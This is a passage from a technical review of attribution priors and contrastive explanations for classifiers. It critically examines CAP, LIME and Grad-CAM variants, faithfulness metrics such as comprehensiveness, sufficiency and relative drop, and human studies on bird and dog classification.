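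3. For each copy, it reads the probability $p_i$ that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives to the correct label as its answer.
4. It converts each probability to $z_i = -1/\log p_i$.
5. It fits one score per word to these values by ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large scores.

The last step finds the scores $\alpha$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{100}\bigl(z_i - \alpha^\top m_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert^2$$

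where $m_i$ has a 1 for every word that copy $i$ keeps and a 0 for every masked word, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(M^\top M + \lambda I)\,\alpha = M^\top z$, where the rows of $M$ are the masks. The penalty guarantees exactly one solution.

The researchers transform the probabilities because a label of several tokens can have a very small probability. Their formula turns 0.01, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 into about 0.2, 1.4, 9.5 and 99.5, which compresses small probabilities and greatly stretches those near 1. If Llama is almost certain of the label for a few masked copies, those copies can dominate the fit.

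The formula also lacks the constant term that a linear fit usually has. With random masks, omitting it shifts all the words' scores by about the same amount. A word with no effect can get a nonzero score, but the ranking stays the same.

### Why the label list adds a comparison

Listing the labels in the prompt should make CAP's scores implicitly contrastive, although CAP never subtracts one label's score from another's. Without the list, Llama spreads probability over query_alarm and all the other text it could write, so keywords that query_alarm shares with similar labels tend to score highly. When the labels are listed, Llama should give most of the probability to them, including set_alarm, and a word then scores highly only if it favours query_alarm over the other labels.

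However, the comparison is with the whole list, which includes many unrelated intents. Suppose that Llama assigned the same probabilities as the invented 77-intent classifier used earlier, and that CAP used every mask of one or two words in "check my alarm" equally often. "Alarm" would score 1.5 and "check" 1.1, so the shared keyword would still rank first. If the logits of the 75 unrelated intents were −3 instead of 0, "check" would score 3.2 and "alarm" 2.5. The label list can therefore help the cue rank above the shared keyword, but only if Llama gives the unrelated intents low probabilities even when "alarm" is missing.

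A more direct prior would use the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of query_alarm and set_alarm. In the example, this would give "alarm" a score of 0 and require only one more probability for each masked copy. The preprint tests neither this option nor CAP without the label list. CAP also differs from LIME in how it masks words, transforms probabilities and weights the copies, so comparing it with LIME can't isolate the effect of the list.

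### Combining three priors

The researchers also combine CAP with LIME scores from Llama and Integrated Gradients scores from RoBERTa-Base. To get the RoBERTa scores, they first train the model with cross-entropy alone and score the training requests. They then train a new copy from scratch with those scores as its prior. They normalise the three sets of scores and take either the mean or the maximum for each word. During training, they compare the result with RoBERTa's own Integrated Gradients scores and set $\beta$ to 1.

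Combining the priors can undo what CAP is meant to achieve. Suppose CAP gives "check" 60% of the credit and "alarm" 40%, but LIME gives them 20% and 80%, and Integrated Gradients 30% and 70%. Averaging the three gives "alarm" the most credit again, at 63%. The researchers want the combined prior to include both words closely tied to the label and words that separate it from similar labels.

### Results with five examples per class

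The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in percent after training on five examples per class. The second figure in each cell is the accuracy on adversarial requests, which GPT-4o produced by adding keywords from another class or replacing the original keywords with them.

| Prior | HWU64 | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.56 / 62.36 | 74.04 / 53.82 | 87.99 / 71.70 |
| Integrated Gradients (IG) | 77.04 / 65.80 | 79.09 / 56.57 | 89.58 / 72.29 |
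| LIME | 77.13 / 66.96 | 78.50 / 56.96 | 89.24 / 74.49 |
| CAP | 76.57 / 66.31 | 78.83 / 57.24 | 89.20 / 73.39 |
| IG and LIME | 77.88 / 66.40 | 78.57 / 57.12 | 89.64 / 73.38 |
| CAP and IG | 78.16 / 66.91 | 78.89 / 57.17 | 89.58 / 74.16 |
| CAP and LIME | 77.50 / 67.38 | 78.31 / 57.32 | 89.00 / 74.19 |
| All three (hybrid) | 79.09 / 70.63 | 78.63 / 58.05 | 89.69 / 74.70 |

Every prior improved accuracy on every dataset, by as much as 5 percentage points on Banking77. The differences between priors were much smaller. CAP classified about 10 more of the 3,080 test requests correctly than LIME on Banking77, and did slightly worse than LIME on the other two datasets. With only five training examples per class, results can also depend on which examples the researchers picked. The preprint doesn't mention repeated runs or give any measure of variation.

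Accuracy on Banking77 was highest when the prior came from Integrated Gradients, which uses neither the label list nor a large language model. Its scores come from a RoBERTa model trained on the same five examples per class. Much of the gain may therefore come from the extra loss term itself, perhaps because it discourages RoBERTa from relying on chance patterns. Training with random word scores as the prior would test this, but the preprint doesn't report that control.

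The hybrid's lead on HWU64 depends on how the researchers combined the priors. It scored 79.09% with the maximum but 77.41% with the mean, which is lower than several simpler combinations scored. They used validation data to choose between the maximum and the mean.

The researchers note that the hybrid helps more on Banking77 (a gain of 4.6 points) and HWU64 (3.5 points), which contain clusters of similar classes, than on CLINC150 (1.7 points). But standard training already made far fewer errors on CLINC150, which left less room for improvement. The hybrid removed 18% of the original errors on Banking77 and 14% on both HWU64 and CLINC150. By this measure, the benefit depends much less on how similar the classes are.

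### Results with the full Banking77 training set

The next table shows the results after training on all of Banking77. Comprehensiveness is the share of confidence that the classifier loses when the highlighted words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the share it loses when only those words remain, so lower is better.

| Measure (%) | No prior | Integrated Gradients | LIME | CAP | Hybrid |
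|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.63 | 93.02 | 92.82 | 93.41 | 93.51 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 70.29 | 77.91 | 75.85 | 78.20 | 84.97 |
| Comprehensiveness | 56.73 | 61.75 | 62.87 | 68.00 | 68.21 |
| Sufficiency | 35.87 | 32.81 | 32.23 | 24.30 | 23.98 |

With more data, the priors add less than one point of ordinary accuracy, in line with Liu and Avci's findings. CAP has a clearer advantage in sufficiency, at 24.30 against 32.23 for LIME. It also had the best sufficiency of the three single priors on every five-example dataset, though only by 0.01 on CLINC150. Both measures follow the classifier's confidence in a single class, so a classifier could also improve on them by relying more on a keyword that similar classes share.

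### Does a prior of shared keywords amplify errors?

In principle, training on LIME scores could make the classifier confuse similar classes more often. In the running example, "alarm" adds 4 to the logit of query_alarm and "check" adds 2, so "check" has 33% of the credit. Suppose the prior gives it only 10%. The classifier could match the prior by reducing the contribution of "check" to 0.44, but this would shrink its margin over set_alarm from 2 to 0.44. It could instead raise the contribution of "alarm" to 18, and if it did the same for set_alarm, the margin would stay at 2. The outcome depends on the rest of the training, where cross-entropy discourages shrinking the margin.

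Average accuracy shows no such harm. LIME priors raised it on all three datasets, including from 74.04% to 78.50% on Banking77 with five examples per class, a net gain of about 137 correct answers. The average could still hide some damage, for example if the prior fixed 187 errors and introduced 50 new ones between similar intents. But in the classes with the most errors, standard training already made most of its mistakes between intents with overlapping keywords, so a large increase in those mistakes would probably have lowered overall accuracy.

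The adversarial requests are a harder test because GPT-4o put keywords from other classes into them. With LIME priors, RoBERTa's accuracy on these requests rose in all four experiments, whereas it should have fallen if the priors had made RoBERTa rely too heavily on shared keywords. On HWU64 and CLINC150, accuracy was higher with LIME than with CAP.

The preprint doesn't report results for each pair of classes, which would settle the question. It gives only a count of the errors that the trained classifier corrected on five-example Banking77, grouped by how much wording the correct and predicted labels shared. The method corrected many errors between labels with high overlap, but more corrections would be expected wherever there were more original errors, and the count leaves out new errors. A useful comparison would give the share of errors corrected at each level of overlap and the number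 of correct answers that became wrong.

The preprint also doesn't show that CAP's keywords overlap less than LIME's. The researchers calculated the overlap between CAP keyword lists, but used it to measure how hard class pairs were when building adversarial requests. Comparing the two methods' lists would directly test whether CAP finds more discriminative words.

### The adversarial requests

The largest improvement in the preprint is in adversarial accuracy on full Banking77, which rose from 70.29% to 84.97%. GPT-4o took the keywords for the adversarial requests from lists based on CAP scores, so the test and the training signal both derive from those scores.

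This could help or hurt a classifier trained with CAP. When GPT-4o adds keywords from another class, the correct label stays the same, so a classifier that relies more on such words should be easier to mislead. When GPT-4o replaces the original keywords, the new request should belong to the new class according to the prompt, but the main text describes the change as a way to mislead the classifier, so the correct label is unclear. If the new class counts as correct, a classifier that relies on CAP's keywords has an advantage, but if the original class does, some requests may have the wrong label. The preprint doesn't report separate results for the two types of attack.

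The shared source can't explain the whole improvement, because Integrated Gradients reached 77.91% without using CAP scores, only slightly below the 78.20% for CAP alone. The hybrid's further gain of almost 7 points is harder to explain, since its ordinary accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than CAP's. Repeated runs and adversarial requests built from independently chosen keywords would show whether this gain is reliable.

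### Evidence from images with stronger controls

In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers with priors that mark the object in each picture. They trained each classifier three times and included controls that used the same object masks only to replace the backgrounds of training images, without any loss on attributions.

Their results show that a closer match to the prior doesn't guarantee better predictions. On one dataset, ordinary training of a vision transformer gave 79.1% accuracy. Two older methods, which push the network's heat maps towards the object, lowered this to 70.1% and 70.8%. Yet the strongest evidence fell on the object in about 91% of images, up from 87%.

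Chen and colleagues' own method is more selective, applying the penalty only to training images that the network classifies correctly with a confidence above 0.75, and only to influential regions outside the object. It reached 79.4% on the same task and improved on ordinary training in all six combinations of dataset and network. But a control with altered backgrounds did better in three of the six, so in those cases using the masks without attributions helped more.

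A similar control for CAP would transfer Llama's knowledge to RoBERTa another way, such as by training RoBERTa to match Llama's probabilities for the 77 intents, which also contain information about similar classes. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the word scores and how much from learning from a larger model.

### Separating the attributions of similar classes

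A different approach needs no prior at all. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Sharpen Focus*, noticed that when an image classifier made a mistake, its Grad-CAM maps for the correct class and the predicted class often overlapped heavily. They added a loss that pushes the two maps apart. For each training image, it compares the map $A^T$ of the correct class with the map $A^{\text{Conf}}$ of the most probable wrong class:

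$$L_{AS} = 2\,\frac{\sum_{ij}\min\bigl(A^T_{ij},\,A^{\text{Conf}}_{ij}\bigr)\,\text{Mask}_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}\bigl(A^T_{ij} + A^{\text{Conf}}_{ij}\bigr)}$$

The mask restricts the comparison to the region where the correct class has its strongest evidence. The loss is 0 if the maps don't overlap there. A second loss keeps an earlier layer's map, which shows finer detail, within the same region.

On the CUB-200 bird dataset, ResNet-50 reached 81.70% accuracy with standard training, 85.15% when the maps of an earlier layer were separated, and 86.20% with the complete method. On ImageNet, the complete method raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.9 points. This fits the idea that separation matters most for similar classes, although the networks and training settings also differed. Wang and colleagues also compared the distributions of the network's confidence in the correct species and in its closest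 rival. The largest gap between the two distributions grew from 0.64 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 means complete separation.

The approach assumes evidence for different classes should lie in different places. This works for two birds that differ in the head and the tail, but not for two that differ only in wing colour, because the wing is the right place to look for both. In "check my alarm", the words have scores of 2, 0 and 4 for query_alarm and 0, 0 and 4 for set_alarm, which gives a loss of 0.8. To lower the loss, the classifier has to stop counting "alarm" towards one of the intents, even though the word is good evidence for both.

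Suppressing shared features may also have a drawback. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) studies networks trained on inputs altered to mislead them. Early in training, features shared by several classes help the networks classify new altered inputs correctly. Later, the networks rely on these features less, because the features also raise the logits of the wrong classes. Adversarial training is very different from training an intent classifier on ordinary requests, but the finding is a reason not to treat every shared feature as harmful.

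### Training on the difference between classes

Another weakness of a loss on single-class attributions is that a network can satisfy it by shifting all logits equally, without learning to separate the classes. If a network subtracts 4 from every logit whenever "alarm" appears, the separation loss for "check my alarm" falls from 0.8 to 0, but all predictions stay the same. The improved accuracy on birds suggests that Wang and colleagues' networks did more than this. CAP's training could have the same problem if it matches attributions of logits, but the preprint doesn't specify whether it uses logits or probabilities.

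Setpal and Liu point out this weakness and train on differences between class maps instead, which such a shift can't affect. Their aim is to stop classifiers from relying on backgrounds. In a dataset where nearly all training images show waterbirds by water and land birds on land, a standard ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 98% on birds in their usual surroundings and 41% on the rest. For a training image of class $t$, their loss is

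$$\log \sum_{k}\exp\Bigl(\sum_{ij} -H_{ij}\,C_{(t,k),ij} + (1-H_{ij})\,\bigl|C_{(t,k),ij}\bigr|\Bigr)$$

where $C_{(t,k)}$ is the map for class $t$ minus the map for class $k$, and $H$ is 1 on the object and 0 on the background. Evidence on the object counts as it does in cross-entropy. Evidence in the background increases the loss whichever class it favours, so the network learns to make its decision from the object. Setpal and Liu report better accuracy under changed backgrounds on several datasets.

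The loss would handle shared keywords well, although it was not designed for similar classes. A developer could mark both "check" and "alarm" as relevant. "Alarm" would still count against play_music but would add nothing to the comparison with set_alarm, so the developer would not need to suppress it. However, the published method applies only to convolutional image networks.

Scharwächter's master's thesis, *Contrastive Attribution Learning in Explainable Neural Text Classification* (2024), applies triplet training to a text classifier's attributions. Each triplet contains an example, a similar example and a counterexample. Training pulls the attributions of the first two together and pushes those of the counterexample away. Scharwächter made the counterexamples by altering the word embeddings instead of the words, so that each word kept its place and its scores remained comparable.

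For some pairs of classes, the explanations then shared fewer features. But the altered embeddings no longer resembled those of real text, so the classifier might not treat real requests from a similar class the same way. *Neural Networks with Feature Attribution and Contrastive Explanations* (Babiker et al., 2022) avoids artificial counterexamples. Its network learns a central vector for each class during training and uses these vectors to explain why it chose one class over another. The paper reports better results than with explanations computed after training.

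## Testing whether an explanation separates similar classes

The Banking77 training experiments judged attributions by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual measures for text. Both start from $p_t(x)$, the probability that the classifier gives the target class for text $x$. If $r$ stands for the highlighted words and $x \setminus r$ for the text without them, then

$$\mathrm{comp} = \frac{p_t(x) - p_t(x \setminus r)}{p_t(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{suff} = \frac{p_t(x) - p_t(r)}{p_t(x)}$$

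Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Some papers leave out the division, and some reverse the sign of sufficiency. Many researchers know the two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. *ERASER* describes its measures as a reasonable start and leaves better ones to further research.

In the "check my alarm" example with 75 unrelated classes, comprehensiveness is 0.88 if the explanation highlights only "alarm" and 0.61 if it highlights only "check". Sufficiency, for which lower is better, is also better for "alarm", at 0.61 against 0.88. Yet "alarm" alone isn't enough to produce the prediction, because it leaves the two alarm intents tied, while "check" alone still makes query_alarm the most probable intent, though with a probability of only 0.09.

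The deletion curve tests a whole ranking by plotting the target's probability as the highest-scoring words or pixels are removed step by step. A smaller area under the curve is better. The average probability after one, two and three deletions is 0.04 if "alarm" is removed first and 0.11 if "check" is removed first. The insertion curve, which adds the highest-scoring parts to an empty or blurred input, also gives a better score when "alarm" comes first. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue more generally that neither curve measures whether an explanation distinguishes a class from a similar one.

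A person asked to mark the decisive word would probably choose "check" and get the worse score. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) describes a related contradiction. Researchers treat human highlights as the gold standard for text explanations, but an explanation close to those highlights may score poorly on both measures because the scores depend on the model.

Counting changed predictions instead of measuring lost probability would improve the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does this for language models, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the prediction changes. The classifier still predicts query_alarm when "alarm" is removed, but removing "check" leaves the two alarm intents tied, so any extra evidence for set_alarm would change the prediction.

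### Optimising the score itself

A high score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives a classifier a detector for the cut-down texts used in these tests, so that it can treat them differently from whole texts. On one ERASER dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of random word scores from 0.05 to 0.65, while the classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

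In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a second network to produce heat maps that maximise the area under the insertion curve. They argue that if this area measures something desirable, optimising it directly is a principled way to get good attributions. That assumption fails for confusable classes when the curve tracks only the target's score. The best possible ranking for "check my alarm" then starts with "alarm", and a better-trained explainer would find that ranking more reliably. But the method accepts other scores, so a developer could instead use the target's probability divided by the combined probability of the target and the foil.

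### Relative drop

Zhang and colleagues, who developed Finer-CAM, proposed a measure that includes the similar class. Let $p_t$ and $p_f$ be the probabilities of the target and the most similar class, and let a star mark their values after masking the highlighted parts. Zhang and colleagues define relative drop as

$$\mathrm{RD} = (p_t - p_t^{*}) - (p_f - p_f^{*})$$

| Word removed | query_alarm: before / after | set_alarm: before / after | Relative drop |
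|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 0.76 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.58 |
| check | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.10 / 0.30 | 0.65 |

The measure now ranks "check" first, but narrowly. Removing "alarm" shrinks both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 7.4, but the gap between them shrinks, and relative drop measures the gap. "Alarm" therefore gets 88% of the score of "check", although it has no effect on the choice between the two intents. If the request contained two cues that each added 1 to query_alarm, instead of one that added 2, removing either cue would give a relative drop of only 0.32, and "alarm" would rank first again.

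The relative probability used in the blurring tests on birds avoids this problem, because removing "alarm" doesn't change it.

Elisha and colleagues also measure the gap between two probabilities, but they remove the parts that an explanation highlights as evidence for the foil over the target. If the explanation is right, removing them should widen the gap in the target's favor. They average the gap over masking levels from 10% to 90% of the image. Highlighting a shared keyword would lower an explanation's score. If it wrongly highlighted "alarm" as evidence for set_alarm, removing the word would cut the gap from 0.65 to 0.08 instead of widening it.

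Elisha and colleagues criticise earlier contrastive measures for multiplying probabilities, which they say can mislead when the foil's initial probability is low. The deletion test for CWOX has this form, multiplying the target's probability by one minus the similar classes' probability. In the alarm example, the product falls from 0.68 to 0.09 without "alarm" and to 0.21 without "check", so the test gives more weight to the shared keyword even though the product includes the probability of set_alarm.

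### Finer-CAM's scores

On Birds-525, a dataset of 525 bird species, Zhang and colleagues compared Finer-CAM with ordinary Grad-CAM on both kinds of measure.

| Heat maps | Deletion (lower is better) | Relative drop, 5% of pixels masked | Relative drop, 10% masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.079 | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.076 | 0.192 | 0.260 |

The deletion score barely changes, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to two limitations of the deletion curve. The curve doesn't account for similar classes, and most of it measures the effect of removing large areas, which is of little use for evaluating a method that highlights small details.

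Relative drop improves, but with 5% of pixels masked the gain is only 1.8 percentage points of probability, about a tenth of Grad-CAM's score. Relative drop rose in 59 of 60 comparisons across two networks, five datasets, three kinds of class activation map and two masking levels.

Using only the second-ranked class as the foil directly optimises relative drop. This raised relative drop to 0.198, but the deletion score was 0.079, the same as for Grad-CAM.

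Relative drop was highest at a comparison strength of 0.8 and slightly lower at 1, where Finer-CAM explains the exact logit margin. This may be because relative drop partly rewards shared evidence, so an explanation that removes all of it scores slightly lower.

Finer-CAM also increased the share of the heat map that falls inside a box drawn around the object, from 0.582 to 0.629 on CUB-200. This means it highlights less background, but the measure doesn't test whether it separates similar species, because the box contains both the wing that differs between two species and the body they share.

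### The circularity objection

Relative drop favors Finer-CAM because it measures a difference between two classes, which is what Finer-CAM explains. Eriksson and colleagues raised the same objection to Wang and Wang's probability-based tests.

In Eriksson and colleagues' version of the pixel-nudging experiment, each explanation did well on the quantity it explains. The weighted and max contrasts raised the target's probability and the network's accuracy, while the ordinary gradient and the mean contrast raised the target's logit. The gain in accuracy is somewhat more independent evidence, since accuracy depends on which class scores highest.

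The problem also arises in text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* discusses Value Zeroing, a method that sets a token's features to zero and measures the effect on the prediction. In theory, no other method should beat it on a deletion test based on probabilities, because the test measures almost the same thing as the method. The choice of which output to explain depends on whether the user wants to know why the request concerns an alarm or why the classifier chose one alarm intent over the other, and a good score on the deletion test can't settle that.

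The tests are still informative, because a heat map computed from gradients in one layer implies a prediction about what will happen when someone hides part of the image, and that prediction can be wrong. Finer-CAM did worse in only one comparison, where relative drop on Birds-525 fell from 0.042 to 0.036, even though the method was explaining the same difference that relative drop measures. The weighted contrast also lost most of its advantage in the reproduction when the second-ranked class had a low probability.

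The results on birds don't seem to depend on how the pixels are hidden. Eriksson and colleagues blurred the unwanted regions, blacked them out, or filled them with the average colour. When they kept only the positive regions of the weighted map, the second-ranked class had a share of 0.759, 0.761 and 0.759, respectively.

Tests based on a margin are therefore most useful for comparing methods that explain the same margin. If Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and word deletion all explain the margin of query_alarm over set_alarm, none has an advantage from its choice of output, but word deletion still has an advantage because it is similar to the test.

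### Tests with a known answer

Another way to avoid the objection is to use evidence that doesn't come from the classifier's probabilities, such as a trait known to distinguish two bird species. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) uses the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak, whose most likely attributes in the CUB-200 annotations are identical. According to a birdwatching website, the grosbeak has a bigger, heavier beak, so the paper marks the beak as the correct explanation.

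Zhang and colleagues tried a similar check with Finer-CAM. For each pair of species, they took the three annotated attributes that differ most and located them using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. In one example, the map of the classifier's decision matched the map for one of these attributes, the bird's crest. But they show only individual examples. The attribute maps also come from Finer-CAM, so the check is only partly independent.

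A mismatch with the annotations is also hard to interpret, because the explanation could still be correct. The classifier may use a trait that the annotations omit, such as the beak for the bunting and the grosbeak, or something irrelevant, such as the background.

Planted cues avoid this uncertainty because the researcher decides what separates the classes. The planted cues described earlier mostly indicated a single label, so they don't test for shared keywords. A suitable test would add one made-up word to every request in two intents and a second made-up word to the requests in only one of them, with all other wording random. An explanation of the intent with both words against the other intent should then highlight the second word, and an explanation of it against an unrelated intent should highlight both. The researcher would still have to confirm that the classifier had learned to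 use both words.

People can also try to predict the model's choice from the explanation. The gain in accuracy from contrastive explanations ranged from about 1.5 percentage points when people predicted GPT-2's next word to far more when they matched CWOX maps to labels, which is an easier task. Two larger studies used dog breeds and bird species, where most participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

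### Checking a label for a dog breed

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether explanations help people decide if a network's label is correct. They used a ResNet-34 image classifier and Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds. The 159 participants in this part of the study each judged 30 test pictures. For each one, they saw the predicted breed, a definition, three sample pictures and the network's confidence.

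Some participants saw nothing more. Others also got one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the predicted class's score;
- a map of the most noticeable object in the picture, made without using the classifier;
- the three most similar training pictures of the predicted breed.

The table shows the percentage of correct decisions on unaltered pictures, half of them with a wrong label.

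| Added to the label and confidence | Label right | Label wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.14 | 41.71 | 58.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.85 | 39.47 | 58.47 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 79.03 | 32.48 | 55.72 |
| Noticeable object | 71.17 | 46.18 | 58.91 |
| Similar training pictures | 79.56 | 33.01 | 56.73 |

Every group missed more than half of the wrong labels. With the three explanations that depend on the classifier, people accepted more of the right labels but also more of the wrong ones, which suggests that these explanations mainly made people more willing to agree. People shown Extremal Perturbation, whose goal is close to sufficiency, caught the fewest wrong labels.

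Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for the original dataset, where most of the network's labels are right. People who saw similar training pictures reached 82.88%, slightly above the 81.14% from automatically accepting every label with a confidence of at least 0.50. People who saw a heat map or only the confidence did worse than this automatic rule. The table suggests that the training pictures, which didn't help people find the network's mistakes, did well in this estimate because they encouraged people to agree with a network that is usually right.

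The study's best-known finding, that explanations hurt accuracy on dogs, comes from a mix of ordinary pictures and ones altered to mislead the network. On that mix, accuracy was 61.71% with confidence alone, 60.56% with Grad-CAM, 57.20% with similar pictures and 56.67% with Extremal Perturbation. Only the last two were significantly worse than confidence alone.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the heat maps often covered a broad part of the dog without picking out a distinguishing feature, and the training pictures often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one. Both problems are expected from explanations based only on the predicted class. The study didn't include a contrastive map or pictures of the closest rival breed, either of which might have helped.

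### Telling bird species apart by their heat maps

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the main task, participants saw a photograph and four heat maps, each for a different class, and chose the map for the correct class. In a second task, they chose the map for the class the model had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in both tasks. The bird studies used CUB-200 and hid the species names.

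| Heat maps | Finding the correct species: model right / wrong (%) | Finding the model's choice: model right / wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2 / 26.4 | 69.2 / 53.6 |
| BagNet | 45.6 / 32.0 | 50.4 / 30.0 |

The Grad-CAM maps differed enough to give people some idea of which species the model preferred. But when the model was wrong, the maps didn't help people find the correct species.

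BagNet scores small patches of an image to make an evidence map for each class, then predicts the class whose map has the highest total. Participants only had to pick the strongest map to find the model's choice, but they did little better than chance when the model was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look alike and may be unsuitable for telling classes apart. Participants saw only the separate maps. Subtracting one map from another would show exactly where the difference between their classes' scores comes from, because each map adds up to its class's score.

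Without species names, participants couldn't judge whether a highlighted feature belonged to a species. They may have chosen the strongest or tidiest map, so the 71.2% figure doesn't show that Grad-CAM found the traits that separate similar birds.

A single map was even less useful for spotting errors. When people saw one prediction with its Grad-CAM map, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones.

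HIVE also tested networks that explain a decision by matching parts of the picture to patches from training images. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE sorted these patches by class and hid their activation values, which is not how such networks reach a decision. This objection doesn't affect the heat-map results.

Both studies found almost no relationship between localisation scores and people's performance. For the dog maps, the correlations with accuracy were between −0.12 and 0.07. The researchers didn't compare deletion curves or relative drop with people's performance.

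Newer studies have improved parts of the design. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), people classify a picture from its highlighted region, and the regions from all four methods are equal in area, so no method has the advantage of revealing more of the picture. But the pictures come from 150 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, few of which are likely to look alike. Having people choose among the most similar classes would test whether the highlighted region shows the features that distinguish them.

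*Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (Shrack, Haucke and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model classifies two photographs as showing the same animal. Experts in the study unanimously agreed that its explanations improved on existing ones. This is encouraging for a fine-grained task, but the next-word study showed that people can prefer an explanation without making better decisions with it.

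### A faithful explanation of a poor classifier

When an explanation highlights only "alarm", the fault may lie in the explanation or in the classifier. In the classifier used so far, "check" decides between the alarm intents, so this explanation leaves out the deciding word. Now suppose a second classifier ignores "check". "Alarm" adds 4.2 to the logit of query_alarm and 4 to that of set_alarm, perhaps because the word was slightly more common in the training requests for query_alarm. Here the explanation is faithful, and the fault lies in the classifier.

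The usual measures don't distinguish the two cases. Comprehensiveness for "alarm" is higher in the second classifier (0.96) than in the first (0.88), even though the second has learned nothing about the difference between the intents. Both sets of highlights would fail a comparison with words marked by people, because both omit "check".

To distinguish the two cases, a developer can remove "check" or replace it with a neutral word and see whether the logit margin changes. In the first classifier the margin falls from 2 to 0, so the original explanation left out a cue that the classifier uses. In the second it stays at 0.2. A contrastive attribution also distinguishes them, because it ranks "check" highest for the first classifier and "alarm" highest for the second. The first case needs a different explanation, and the second needs better training data or a different training method.

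An explanation that looks wrong may therefore be the most useful one. In one of Eriksson and colleagues' bird photographs, the weighted contrast put much of the evidence for the top class on a few spots in the background, which suggests that the network was using the background as well as the bird. A localisation measure would give this map a low score, even if the map correctly shows what the network relied on.
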